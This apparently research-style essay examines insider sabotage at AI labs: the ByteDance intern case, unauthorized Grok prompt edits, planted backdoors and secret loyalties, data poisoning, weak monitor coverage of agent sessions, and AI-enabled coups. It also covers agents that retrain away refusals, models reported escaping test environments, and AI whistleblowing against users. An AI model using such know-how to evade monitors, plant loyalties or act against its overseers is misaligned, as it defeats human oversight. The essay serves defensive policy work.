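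Nobody knows who the saboteur was, so the motive is also unknown. A grudge against the company seems at least as plausible as terrorism. The saboteur may have kept working at the plant for years.

Doel also casts doubt on the idea that long training filters out dangerous people. Wrecking the turbine took access to the building and knowledge of one valve, but not the great skill needed to design a turbine. Some kinds of damage at an AI lab may be similar, and a person who could never have built a model might still be able to ruin one.

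### Bunn and Sagan's ten lessons

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide for people who protect nuclear sites. Nuclear operators routinely share reports of accidents but rarely of thefts and sabotage, so each has to learn from its own mistakes. The guide therefore collects mistakes made by other organisations, such as armies and banks, and draws a warning from each.

| What managers shouldn't do | An example from the guide |
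|---|---|
| Assume that it can't happen in their organisation | Indian officials suggested moving Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter in 1984. She refused, and two of them killed her. |
| Trust background checks to solve the problem | Thieves took £26 million from a Northern Irish bank in 2004, allegedly by kidnapping the families of two managers. |
| Assume that somebody will act on red flags | The army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan openly defended suicide bombers for years, then killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. |
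| Dismiss the possibility of conspiracies | A group at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1998. |
| Rely on a single protective measure | Researchers secretly defeated all 120 types of tamper-evident seal that they tested, in about five minutes each. |
| Ignore culture and disgruntled staff | Guards at a Tennessee uranium store got so used to false alarms that an 82-year-old nun reached the building in 2012. |
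| Forget that insiders know the defences | Hanssen checked the FBI's database for his own name. |
| Assume that staff follow the rules | Guards at the same Tennessee site learned up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target. |
| Worry only about malice | A director of the CIA handled secret files on an insecure computer connected to the internet. |
| Prepare only to prevent an incident, not to limit the damage | Before the Fukushima accident, Japanese regulators discouraged a drill for an earthquake at a nuclear plant. Local officials practised for heavy snow instead. |

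The Fort Hood case shows best how colleagues can watch a danger grow and do nothing. Hasan's superiors didn't remove him partly because removing an officer took a lot of time and paperwork, the army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. He was also about to transfer to another base, where others would be responsible for him. His written reviews were all positive. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew that he was e-mailing a suspected terrorist, but each thought the other was monitoring the messages.

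Most of this could easily happen at an AI lab. A manager who has doubts about an engineer with very rare skills has a strong incentive to praise the engineer and approve a move to another team.

Bunn and Sagan recommend overlapping defences, realistic tests by people who think like hackers, and rewards for employees who find weaknesses. They would watch most closely the staff who know most about the security system. They would also drop pointless rules, because people who ignore one rule get used to ignoring others. They recommend treating employees decently, too. In one study they cite, 92% of computer sabotage cases followed a setback at work such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Complaint procedures that solve problems are a cheap defence, and they might also give a worried engineer a way to raise concerns.

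Some of these measures could work against whistleblowers. The kind of records that would have exposed Hanssen's searches would also show a lab's chief which engineer had copied files for a regulator. The guide mostly assumes that managers are honest and the danger comes from their staff. If the chief may be the one misusing the models, someone outside the chief's control has to hold the records too.

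Managers who try to reduce the danger by hiring for loyalty could make it worse. Hanssen appeared loyal for two decades. A lab that rejected all independent-minded applicants would also exclude many of the people most willing to report its chief.

### How common are insiders like these?

The four cases show that a trusted person can do great harm, but they are famous because they are unusual, so they don't show how often it happens. Many thousands of scientists have been trusted with dangerous pathogens or nuclear secrets, and very few are known to have betrayed that trust. This supports Amodei's claim about skilled people, at least for mass killing.

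Bunn and Sagan's figures cover only discovered incidents. Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This gives managers reason to worry more about insiders than burglars, but it doesn't show how many insiders steal. An American study they cite found 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, mostly attributed to insiders. That count is closer to a base rate, but it may include accidents and leaves out any sabotage that was mistaken for an accident.

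The missing cases probably differ systematically from the known ones. Investigators learned of Doel because a turbine stopped, and of the anthrax letters because people fell ill. The FBI might never have caught Hanssen without the Russian source. A 1999 count of known FBI spies would have left him out, although he had been spying on and off for 20 years.

An organisation can't conclude much from having found no malicious insiders. Suppose a lab has found none in five years. If it would have caught every one, it can be fairly confident that there were no more than about three, because when three cases are expected, the chance of seeing none is only 5%. If it catches one in three, which is roughly the share of corporate frauds that come to light in normal times, the limit rises to nine. If it catches one in ten, the limit is 30.

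Looking harder for warning signs helps less than the famous cases suggest. In the study of computer sabotage, 97% of the culprits had worried a supervisor or coworker before the attack. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, five of whom are planning sabotage, and all five behave oddly. If a tenth of the innocent staff also behave oddly at some point, there are about 500 false alarms, and only one suspect in 100 is guilty. The supervisor who dismissed Wauck's warning was wrong about Hanssen, but most reports that a colleague's relative has unexplained cash don't involve a spy. A quick, discreet check, such as reading the log of Hanssen's computer searches, makes more sense than ignoring such reports or treating everyone as a suspect.

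Labs can limit access without having to guess who is guilty. A hidden project is more likely to be exposed when many people know about it, because only one of them has to talk, but wide access also makes harm by a lone insider more likely, because only one person with access has to be willing. If 200 people can change a model's training data without a second person's approval, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing that access in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is 18%. With 20 people, it is 2%.

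## Does cheap, hidden sabotage escape the check?

An act that needs only one willing person gives nobody else a chance to refuse. If a project needs 100 people and each has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that they all go along with it is less than 1%. For a team of four it is 81%, and for a lone insider who has already agreed it is 100%.

Large projects also leave traces that small ones don't. A lab that puts 100 people on a project has to find them managers and computing power, and someone in finance may wonder what the money is for. An engineer who changes one file leaves no trace in the budget. The check then depends on bystanders noticing the damage and on technical tests that may miss it.

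### An intern at ByteDance

The best-documented case at an AI company is from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In August 2024 it dismissed Tian Keyu, a student intern on its commercialisation technology team. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance accused him of tampering with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources. The company notified his university and sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

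Tian was junior, but he shared computers with the people whose training runs failed and worked alongside them. The failures looked like technical faults. Wu (2024), in *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training*, cites a Chinese news report that training became unstable, the results disappointed everyone, and a specialist team couldn't find the cause.

Tian and his former teammates disagree about how long the interference lasted. In 2024 Tian repeatedly denied doing anything wrong, according to the South China Morning Post. In October 2026 he said on a podcast that he had stopped a colleague's programs about five times in roughly ten days, and that he lost his access soon after the company found out (DoNews, 2026). Former teammates then published a long technical report. According to Huxiu's summary, they say the interference began in March 2024, affected several projects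 and continued until they caught him on 30 July. Tian had not answered the report by mid-October.

The teammates' report is one side's account, but three people signed it. If they are right, capable engineers worked for more than four months alongside the person who was making their experiments fail.

The known damage was modest. ByteDance told the press that its commercial models were fine, and that rumours of 8,000 disrupted chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated (Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and give up his wages as an intern, and ByteDance has appealed, according to Huxiu's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026).

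Tian's career survived the dispute. A paper he co-wrote won an award at a leading AI conference in December 2024 (Xu, 2024), and investors later put nearly $30 million into his start-up, valuing it at $200 million. The court treated his conduct as a breach of contract, but other saboteurs may fare much worse. In Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, an engineer surnamed Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison (Sina, 2026).

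Amodei's reassurance about skilled people was about mass murder. Quarrels over who gets the computers are far more common, and a promising career doesn't prevent them.

### Two changes to Grok

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction for it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI cofounder blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it once users pointed it out.

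The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. California time on 14 May. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to dozens of posts on X, including some on unrelated subjects. Users noticed the same day. On 15 May xAI announced that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each question. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's admission that its review process for such changes "was circumvented in this incident".

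Neither change required retraining the model. Whoever made them only had to edit text that the chatbot read while running, and xAI could undo the changes by editing the text back.

xAI promised extra checks on employees, constant monitoring and publication of Grok's system prompts. It didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes. Outsiders therefore have only the company's word that this was a lone insider. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, so the person responsible may have expected the boss to approve.

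Users caught the May change to Grok within hours, while ByteDance's engineers took at least days to find the sabotage at their company. Grok's change was probably caught faster because millions of people could see its replies, and the replies were absurd. If the new instructions had affected only questions about a few suppliers, the change might have lasted much longer.

### From damage to secret loyalty

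*AI Integrity*, by Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne, distinguishes between degrading a model and subverting it. A degraded model is less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. A subverted model works normally most of the time but also serves the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne rank three kinds of subversion by how much each worries them, from broad political bias to secret loyalties.

| What the attacker achieves | Was it possible in early 2026? | How the lab might find out |
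|---|---|---|
| A worse model | Yes | Scores fall on ordinary performance tests |
| A broad political bias | Yes | Testers ask many questions on political subjects |
| A simple backdoor | Yes | Ordinary tests will probably miss it; examining the model's internal workings may help |
| A secret loyalty that the model pursues on its own initiative | Not yet, but perhaps soon | No reliable method, because the model may hide it |

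The ByteDance case doesn't fit the table, because the target was the training process, not the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks out of their paper but consider them quite plausible, especially in a race between the United States and China.

They think broad bias is the easiest kind of subversion to detect because it shows up whenever testers ask about politics. That reasoning doesn't cover the chief's model in the secret-loyalty example, which slightly favours one company's logistics business. Testers know to look for a slant towards a government or a party because people argue about those things, but few would think to check for a bias like this one. It would be simple to measure, but only for someone who already suspected it.

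Banerjee and Aarne believe that a backdoor differs from a sophisticated secret loyalty mainly in how capable the model is, and much less in what the attacker does. A model with little ability to plan can only follow a narrow rule, whereas a more capable one could work out how to help whoever it is secretly loyal to and when to behave well. If they are right, an attacker might not have to do much more work to make greater harm possible.

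Their view that models weren't yet capable of this dates from early 2026, before models escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. Nobody has shown a model keeping up a complicated loyalty to a particular person over months of ordinary use, but a lack of initiative is now a weaker reason to think a model couldn't.

In 2025 researchers found that a small, nearly constant number of poisoned documents can be enough to put a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Many people had assumed that the largest models would be harder to corrupt, because each document is a smaller share of their training data. The finding suggests that a large training set protects a lab less than its staff might hope.

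### How far could one person get?

There are good reasons to doubt that a lone engineer could do what the chief wants. Researchers have only demonstrated making a model produce a particular kind of bad output under particular conditions, and the 2025 experiments used models much smaller than a frontier model. It is harder to make a model favour one person sensibly across thousands of situations while keeping it excellent at everything else. Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether an attacker could do this by tampering with the general data a model first learns from, because the attacker can't control which data the lab keeps or what the model learns from it.

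The lab may also undo the sabotage without knowing it was there. A frontier model goes through several stages of training, often under different teams, and each team can weaken or expose sabotage from an earlier stage. The lab then tests the model, releases it to people who use it in ways nobody planned, and replaces it within months. An engineer who wanted a hidden loyalty to last would have to get it into the next model too, perhaps after moving to another team. This is much easier with help from people in data, training and testing, but each of them could refuse or talk.

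These obstacles make success less likely without ruling it out. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models backdoors that survived the usual safety training. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got a backdoor into R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, that let users get past the model's safety rules. The effect was simple, but one person working alone had changed a real product from outside the lab.

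A lone insider could also do harm in ways that take less precision than giving a model a secret loyalty, such as making a model worse or misusing the lab's best model without changing it. Insiders get those models before anybody else. Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They add that some staff use versions without the safety filters that customers get. An employee with such a model might carry out a cyberattack that would otherwise have taken a skilled team.

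One person acting alone probably poses the greatest threat when the aim is crude harm, and the smallest when the aim is a subtle loyalty that has to last for years. Staff have a better chance of stopping the subtle plan because it is more likely to need several of them.

### Finding a backdoor afterwards

Labs could rely less on their staff if a test could reveal any tampering in a finished model. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, spent several years pursuing such a test through a programme called TrojAI, which began work in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

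One way to find hidden behaviour in a model is to check its weights for statistical oddities without running it. This is quick, and it worked best on small models when investigators had similar clean models for comparison. In large models the signs were too faint. The other way is to work backwards to find the input that triggers the behaviour. This needs much more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

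Neither approach transfers easily to today's chatbots. A method that found backdoors in image-recognition models often failed on language models, and there are far too many possible sentences to search through. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. Removing a backdoor is also difficult, because the people repairing the model can't be sure they have removed all of it.

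The programme also found that models pick up similar weaknesses by accident. A model might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, and somebody could exploit that shortcut just like a planted one. So even if a colleague finds a flaw that an engineer planted, the engineer can blame messy data, which is often the real cause of such flaws.

Looking at the training data first helps, but not enough. *AI Integrity* describes an experiment in which an AI system screened data for tampering and missed it, even though the researchers had told it exactly what to look for. Investigators have a better chance when they already suspect a specific behaviour, because they have far less to search for. A colleague's suspicion could therefore help the technical team a great deal, even without proof.

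### Should objectors sabotage a project they think is wrong?

An engineer who hates what the lab is doing but doesn't want to resign may also be tempted to do some damage. Early in 2026, just after OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract, a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI employees*, urged the company's staff to "stop doing good work". It argued that they didn't need to quit, that they could overlook bugs, skip reviewing code and relax in pointless meetings, and that another company would hire them if OpenAI fired them.

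Several readers strongly disagreed, including some who also thought badly of OpenAI. One argued that employees agree, at least implicitly, to work in their employer's interests, and that someone who can easily leave has no excuse for pretending to do so. Others replied that a contract only obliges people to do particular tasks, and that OpenAI had broken its side of the agreement by giving up its original charitable purpose. The first reader conceded this was a fair point but still wanted anyone proposing sabotage to make a much more careful case for it.

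Another reader distinguished working to rule from ordinary sabotage. People who work to rule do only what their contracts require, and trade unions have long used the tactic openly. Planting flaws in code or getting good colleagues fired involves deceiving people. The post's list mixed the two, since an engineer who deliberately ignores a bug and pretends to have missed it is lying.

The most thoughtful reply came from someone who had once considered taking a job at OpenAI in order to do it badly. They had found it a close call but weren't willing to do it. Turning against an employer after joining in good faith seemed far worse to them, because anyone who learned of it would have reason to distrust every other promise they had made. They would make an exception only if the fate of the world were at stake, and only with much more confidence than anyone could have in this case (*OpenAI employees*).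 The original poster stood by the main point but wondered whether to take the post down and write a better version.

In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence argued randomly assigned sides of whether it is ethical to work at an AI company. Ben, who had to defend working there, wouldn't endorse secret sabotage in current conditions. He preferred an open approach, in which a worried recruit would publish a list of red lines before joining and agree to resign if two out of three trusted outsiders said it was time. Lawrence doubted that many people would agree to this, or that a lab would hire them if they did.

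Sabotage also has practical problems. Some staff will work badly and others won't, so the product may come out on time but less safe. If only one lab's objectors slow down, a rival may get ahead, possibly a more careless one. Secret sabotage won't change leaders' minds, because they will blame the delays on bad luck or bad engineers. If they discover it, they will have a reason to distrust everyone who has objected, including people who only wanted to report a problem.

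The four engineers training a model to favour the chief have a better excuse for sabotage than most, because making the training fail would give customers an honest model and harm only the chief. But the chief could try again with four other people. The engineers would do more good by reporting the plan, unless they had strong reasons to think nobody would act on the report before the model reached customers.

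Tian, too, said he was acting out of justice. He said the colleague had been stopping other people's programs while managers did nothing, and that he was answering violence with violence. The former teammates say the first project affected used fewer than 100 chips, when nobody was monopolising the computers. Whichever account is true, people in the middle of a quarrel are poor judges of whether they have a right to do secret damage.

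### Safeguards that don't depend on conscience

A lab can make sabotage harder without knowing who might try it. The simplest rule is that nobody can change the training data or release a model alone. An insider acting alone would then need a second person, who could refuse.

In the earlier example, 200 people at a lab can each change the training data alone, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing that access in a year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 18%. If every change needs approval from a randomly chosen colleague who reads it properly, a bad change gets through only when that colleague is corrupt too, and the yearly chance falls to about 0.02%. If culprits can choose their own approvers, the risk is higher, because any two corrupt people in the lab could work together. The chance that the lab has at least two is 1.7%, and they would still have to find each other.

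But approvers are busy, and if an honest colleague misses half of the harmful changes, the yearly chance is still nearly 10%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on approvers paying attention, and a lab that asks them to approve 50 changes in a morning won't get much of it. The software also has to enforce the rule, because people can bypass a review process, as someone did at xAI in May 2025.

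Banerjee and Aarne recommend several other measures. Logs that nobody can secretly alter would show who changed what and when. Provenance records would show where each piece of training data came from and which AI model, if any, wrote it. Before release, the lab could confirm that the model is exactly the one it tested. It could also occasionally add known bad samples to the data to see whether its filters catch them.

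Logs and provenance records mostly help after somebody has become suspicious. ByteDance's engineers wouldn't have learned from them that they had a saboteur, but might have been able to trace the problem in an afternoon instead of spending months confused. Records could also deter people, as a real risk of detection might have deterred Hanssen. But complete records are expensive, because saving a full copy of a huge model at every step of its training would take an enormous amount of storage. Even with those records, an auditor who repeats the training may get a slightly different model because the process is partly random.

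Some protections against a lone insider help a dishonest chief. *AI Integrity* suggests dividing the work on data filters among separate teams, so no one person knows how to get past all of them. According to the paper, this slows the work and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system. They may answer directly to the chief, who can also override security rules or order two people to approve the same change. This is another reason for someone outside the chief's control to hold the records.

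Programmes against insider threats usually combine vetting, limits on access and monitoring for unusual behaviour. They should also follow Bunn and Sagan's advice to take complaints seriously. Tian says he first raised the problem with his managers, without success. If Tian's account of his motive is true, a manager who settled the dispute might have saved ByteDance much more than any monitoring software.

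Customers can protect themselves a little by not depending on one lab. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. The legislator's aide could ask two companies' models to summarise the same bill. If only one summary made the bill look worse, the aide would have something to investigate. This works unless the same person has tampered with both models, or both have the same unintentional flaw.

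All of these measures take time, and *AI Integrity* concludes that market incentives alone probably won't produce enough investment in them. A lab racing its competitors can count the hours its engineers spend waiting for approvals, but it can't observe the sabotage that those approvals prevented.

### Telling regulators about insiders

Regulators could press labs to do more if they knew how exposed each lab was. Delaney and colleagues propose that labs write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The section on insider threats would cover how much harm the model could help someone do, how the lab vets its staff and handles security violations, and how many people have each level of access. Labs would send this section to regulators confidentially, because publishing their weaknesses would help the next culprit.

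The law is less specific. California's SB 53 makes large developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has almost the same wording. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more direct. Companies that sign it promise to protect against insider threats and to describe their security measures to the AI Office.

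A regulator with such reports could ask why one lab lets 200 people change training data on their own when a rival lets only 20. It would find it much harder to tell whether the reports were true. A lab that has never caught a malicious insider will honestly report that it has found none, and a lab chief with a hidden project won't report it.

Labs tell the public little about which insiders they couldn't stop. Anthropic was unusually frank in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the security standard for its most capable models, it promised controls against insiders who had no access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded insiders who had or could request such access, and insiders working for a state. The company therefore didn't promise to stop these people, though it didn't quite admit that it couldn't. The standard mainly covered theft, but many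 of the same people would also be well placed to tamper with a model.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the February 2026 version lists sabotage by AI systems themselves as a threat. OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards to withstand malicious people both inside and outside the company. Delaney and colleagues still describe insider threats as a gap in what labs report, and ask for more than the industry currently provides.

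## What happens when AI systems do the work that staff might refuse?

The chief in the secret-loyalty example has to ask four engineers for help, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. If AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little help) could do the same work, the chief wouldn't have to ask anyone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let leaders act without willing helpers, and that one person might then be able to seize control of a country.

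### From loyal staff to loyal machines

Today even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something much worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Soldiers are better placed to stop a coup than physicists were to stop the atomic bomb, because a coup needs particular units to act within hours and its leaders have no time to replace them.

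People can also withdraw their cooperation later. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country.

Advanced AI systems that obey one person could replace staff who might refuse orders. A company might take the first steps for ordinary reasons. The coup report describes a hypothetical lab that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers convince the lab that this would make the system less productive. Planting a secret loyalty in a model may not be illegal, so the system might do it if the head of the lab asked.

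The chief could then order this AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief, and no other human would need to know. Those models would help build their successors and make them loyal too. The lab might eventually supply AI systems to the armed forces, and those systems would have the same secret loyalty. Davidson thinks a plotter could seize power with the loyalty of 10% of a military's AI systems if the other 90% did nothing in the confusion.

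The report acknowledges that all this requires AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, when planting a loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would have been very difficult because it took so much technical work. Davidson adds that a lab keeps old models and records of its training data, so a test invented five years later could still expose the chief. The plotters would ideally include both the people who shape a model's goals and the people who test it, much like the chief's four engineers. The argument therefore depends on how much of those people's work AI agents can do, and on who is watching the agents.

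### How much work have the labs handed over?

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) provide the best collection of figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and they use "handoff" to mean delegating a lab's research and development to AI agents. They worry mainly about agents with harmful goals of their own, but a dishonest lab chief would benefit from the same changes.

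| Figure | What it measures | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% (November 2026) | Code added to Anthropic's codebase that its model Claude wrote | Decide what most of the code is for |
| 26% (August 2026), up from under 1% in February | Anthropic's AI research and development in which AI "leads", meaning that it does most of a task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve the results |
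| Under 0.01% | Agents' activity at Anthropic and OpenAI that reaches a human safety reviewer | Read a few of the cases that automated monitors flag |

The share of code is the least informative of these. An engineer who hasn't typed a line in months may still know what a program does and why the company wants it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the real productivity gain was unclear.

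The 26% is more relevant, because a person who makes only a general request sees much less of how the work is done. The figure is Anthropic's measurement of itself, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic also reports that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any part of AI research that the company measured. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from August to October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that AI was speeding up progress mainly by helping researchers, and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

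People read very few records of what AI agents do, which limits the chance that a colleague will notice misuse. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 of the 50 to 100 million records of agents' sessions each week, and people read about 50 of those flagged. If the chief's agents needed 1,000 sessions in one week to prepare the slanted training data, and the monitor flagged them at its usual rate, it would flag one or two. The chance that a person read either would be at most 0.1%. If the monitor flagged all 1,000, the chance that a person read at least one would be about 40%. These estimates assume that people pick flagged sessions at random, but Anthropic has AI filter and summarise them first. Detection therefore depends mostly on the monitor, and the chief's own company decides what the monitor looks for.

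People still set the direction of research and approve major decisions, such as starting an expensive training run or releasing a model. This gives some protection against an AI system with its own plans, but much less against a chief executive, who is one of the people approving those decisions. Pistillo and colleagues list the others as chief scientists, senior safety officers and safety committees. An honest chief scientist could still say no, but would have to detect the deception in a proposal written by the chief executive's AI agents. In one trial that the paper cites, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time.

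Agents already do much of the work that the coup report described, but people are still involved. The companies expect agents to be able to develop their own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028. Experts at a July 2025 workshop, described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, disagreed about such forecasts. Some expected AI research to be fully automated, while others saw its automation as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes the second view less plausible, though the last few tasks may be harder to automate.

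### Fewer people to lose and fewer witnesses

A walkout disrupts a lab less when agents do most of the work. In the earlier example, 20 of a lab's 200 engineers resigned over a military contract, and the lab lost just under 4% of a year's work. If agents did 90% of the work and could carry on without those 20 people, the loss would be about 0.4%.

The chance that someone reports a hidden project also falls. If each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it each year, the made-up rate used earlier, cutting the number who know from 100 to two reduces the chance of exposure within a year from 63% to 2%. If AI agents do all the work, the chief is the only person who could report it.

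Staff who aren't involved in the misuse also see less of it when AI systems do the work. An engineer who handles training data manually might notice the documents praising the chief's businesses, but one who only reads an agent's weekly summary might see them described as "improved coverage of business news".

The researchers Axios described as worried about their future bargaining power may well be right. Forethought suggests that researchers at AI labs organise now, while their salaries show how much their employers need them. They could agree on uses of AI that they won't support and enforce those limits with boycotts. To avoid trouble with competition law, each researcher could make the pledge individually. The model is the Federation of American Scientists, which people from the Manhattan Project founded in 1945. It supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian rather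 than military control. There is good reason to campaign early, because a law can remain in force after its supporters lose their leverage.

### Could the last few engineers become harder to replace?

The walkout calculation depends on agents being able to carry on without the people who left, and they may not be. If agents finish an experiment in an hour but wait a day for somebody to choose the next one, that person limits how fast the work goes. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

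Suppose a lab that used to need 200 engineers now needs only 20, so each does 5% of the remaining human work instead of 0.5%. If five left on the same day, a quarter of the lab's agents might have nobody to direct them. Labs seem to value such people highly. Lilian Weng, one of the cofounders who left Thinking Machines, was reportedly going back to OpenAI to work on AI that helps improve its successors.

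A lab that uses AI systems to cut its engineers from 200 to 20 has fewer people to keep happy, and could pay each of them ten times as much without increasing its wage bill. It can also choose which 20 to keep. Even if it chose at random, and each engineer independently had a 5% chance of refusing to help with a given project, there would be a 36% chance that none of the 20 refused. With 200 engineers, at least one would almost certainly refuse.

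The remaining staff are also the most obvious target for further automation, because the rest of the work can't proceed without them. Choosing the next experiment takes judgement, and AI is improving at it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test at difficult points in real research sessions, where Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. In another experiment, nine agents working in parallel closed 97% of a performance gap on a safety research problem, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in a week.

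An engineer's leverage could therefore rise for a while and then fall to almost nothing. While it is high, a few engineers acting together might stop an open project that even a large walkout couldn't have stopped before. Their leverage would do little to stop a hidden project, because the chief wouldn't give any of them a reason to walk out.

### Models that refuse

Perhaps the AI systems that replace staff could refuse in their place. Forethought wants labs to write rules requiring their models to follow the law and forbidding them from helping anyone plant a secret loyalty or get around the lab's security. The labs would then train the models to follow these rules and have several independent groups try to make the models break them.

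A model like this would have some advantages over an engineer, since it has no mortgage or shares to lose and doesn't need to be the first to speak up. But an excuse that fools one engineer may not fool the next, while copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A chief who found wording that one copy accepted could use it with thousands of others.

The chief could also divide the work among AI agents as easily as among people, so that no single request looked suspicious. Forethought acknowledges that some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions, and wants labs to keep records and check them for patterns. A model cannot refuse every request involving backdoors without blocking safety researchers, who plant them on purpose to learn how to find them.

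A determined lab chief could probably get around an AI system's refusals. Labs often keep "helpful-only" models, which have few restrictions, for their own staff. Technical staff also routinely retrain models for legitimate research, and retraining can weaken a model's refusals. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use a helpful-only model, or not making one at all. Today the chief would still need somebody's help to get around such rules, and that person could refuse. Once AI agents do the retraining, the chief would need only one model that didn't refuse to retrain the others.

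### Models that report wrongdoing

A model could report misuse as well as refuse to help with it. Forethought proposes that AI systems should alert independent parties when a user asks for help with a coup, which it calls "AI whistleblowing". An agent might see every file in a project that its leader had deliberately divided among staff. Agents also leave written records that other AI systems can search, so they are in principle easier to audit than human employees.

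One objection is false alarms. At 50 million sessions a week, a model that wrongly reported one session in a million would make 50 false accusations a week, or about 2,600 a year. Some would come from mistaking security exercises or fiction for real plans. A model often knows little about the situation beyond what users tell it, so someone could give it forged documents to get a rival investigated. Companies might also hesitate to give confidential work to a system that could send it to a regulator.

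Teaching models to act against their users whenever the models judge it justified is also risky. No lab can yet guarantee what goals its models have, and in 2026 agents from several companies broke into other organisations' computers. A model with bad judgement or bad goals could do a lot of damage in the mistaken belief, or on the pretext, that it was exposing a crime.

Limiting what an AI model can report, and to whom, might avoid the worst problems with AI whistleblowing. The model could report only attempts to tamper with training or monitoring, and only to recipients that people had chosen in advance, such as a board committee and a regulator. Humans would investigate before anyone acted on a report.

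The lab runs the computers, so the chief could disconnect the channel or retrain the model not to use it. A regulator could make this harder by requiring the system to send a daily test message. The chief would then have to fake the messages or explain why they had stopped.

### Security that also binds the chief

Forethought thinks a lab's security must also work against its most senior executives, since they are the most likely to demand exceptions. It recommends some familiar measures, such as separate teams for different stages of development and several reviewers for any code.

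It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model. A program turns the model's billions of numbers into a short code, and even a tiny change to the model produces a different code. If several organisations keep copies of the code, they can check later whether anyone has altered the model. This would catch a chief who added a secret loyalty after training, but not one who added it during training, because the fingerprint would then come from a model that was already disloyal.

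A lab chief who wants to overrule internal safeguards can complain that they slow the company down, so safeguards that take little time are more likely to survive. A fingerprint held by an outsider is even safer, because the chief can't order the outsider to delete it.

Forethought proposes keeping human teams in charge of the separate stages even after AI could do all the work. A lab that did this would deliberately move more slowly than it could, to keep some people who are able to refuse. This is the most direct way to preserve the check that staff provide, but a lab competing with others to move fast would be under constant pressure to give it up.

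### Capabilities in several hands

Auditors, governments and ordinary employees would have a better chance of finding an AI's secret loyalty if they could use models as good as the chief's. Forethought would share strategic advice widely, give research models to a lab's staff and auditors, and give powerful hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. It would share military capabilities much less widely, because making them available to everyone could help terrorists.

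The chief could cut off outsiders' access, but they would notice, and a contract could make it costly. Keeping the best model secret and sharing the second best would be easier. The chief has less control over competitors. As long as several labs have models of similar quality, their rivalry limits how far ahead any chief can get, whether or not anyone has agreed to share. According to the report, this may not last, because training costs are rising and a lab that automates its research first could get far ahead of the others. A government could also merge the leading projects, which would remove the independent labs best able to check each other's models.

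### The auditors that six companies promised to hire

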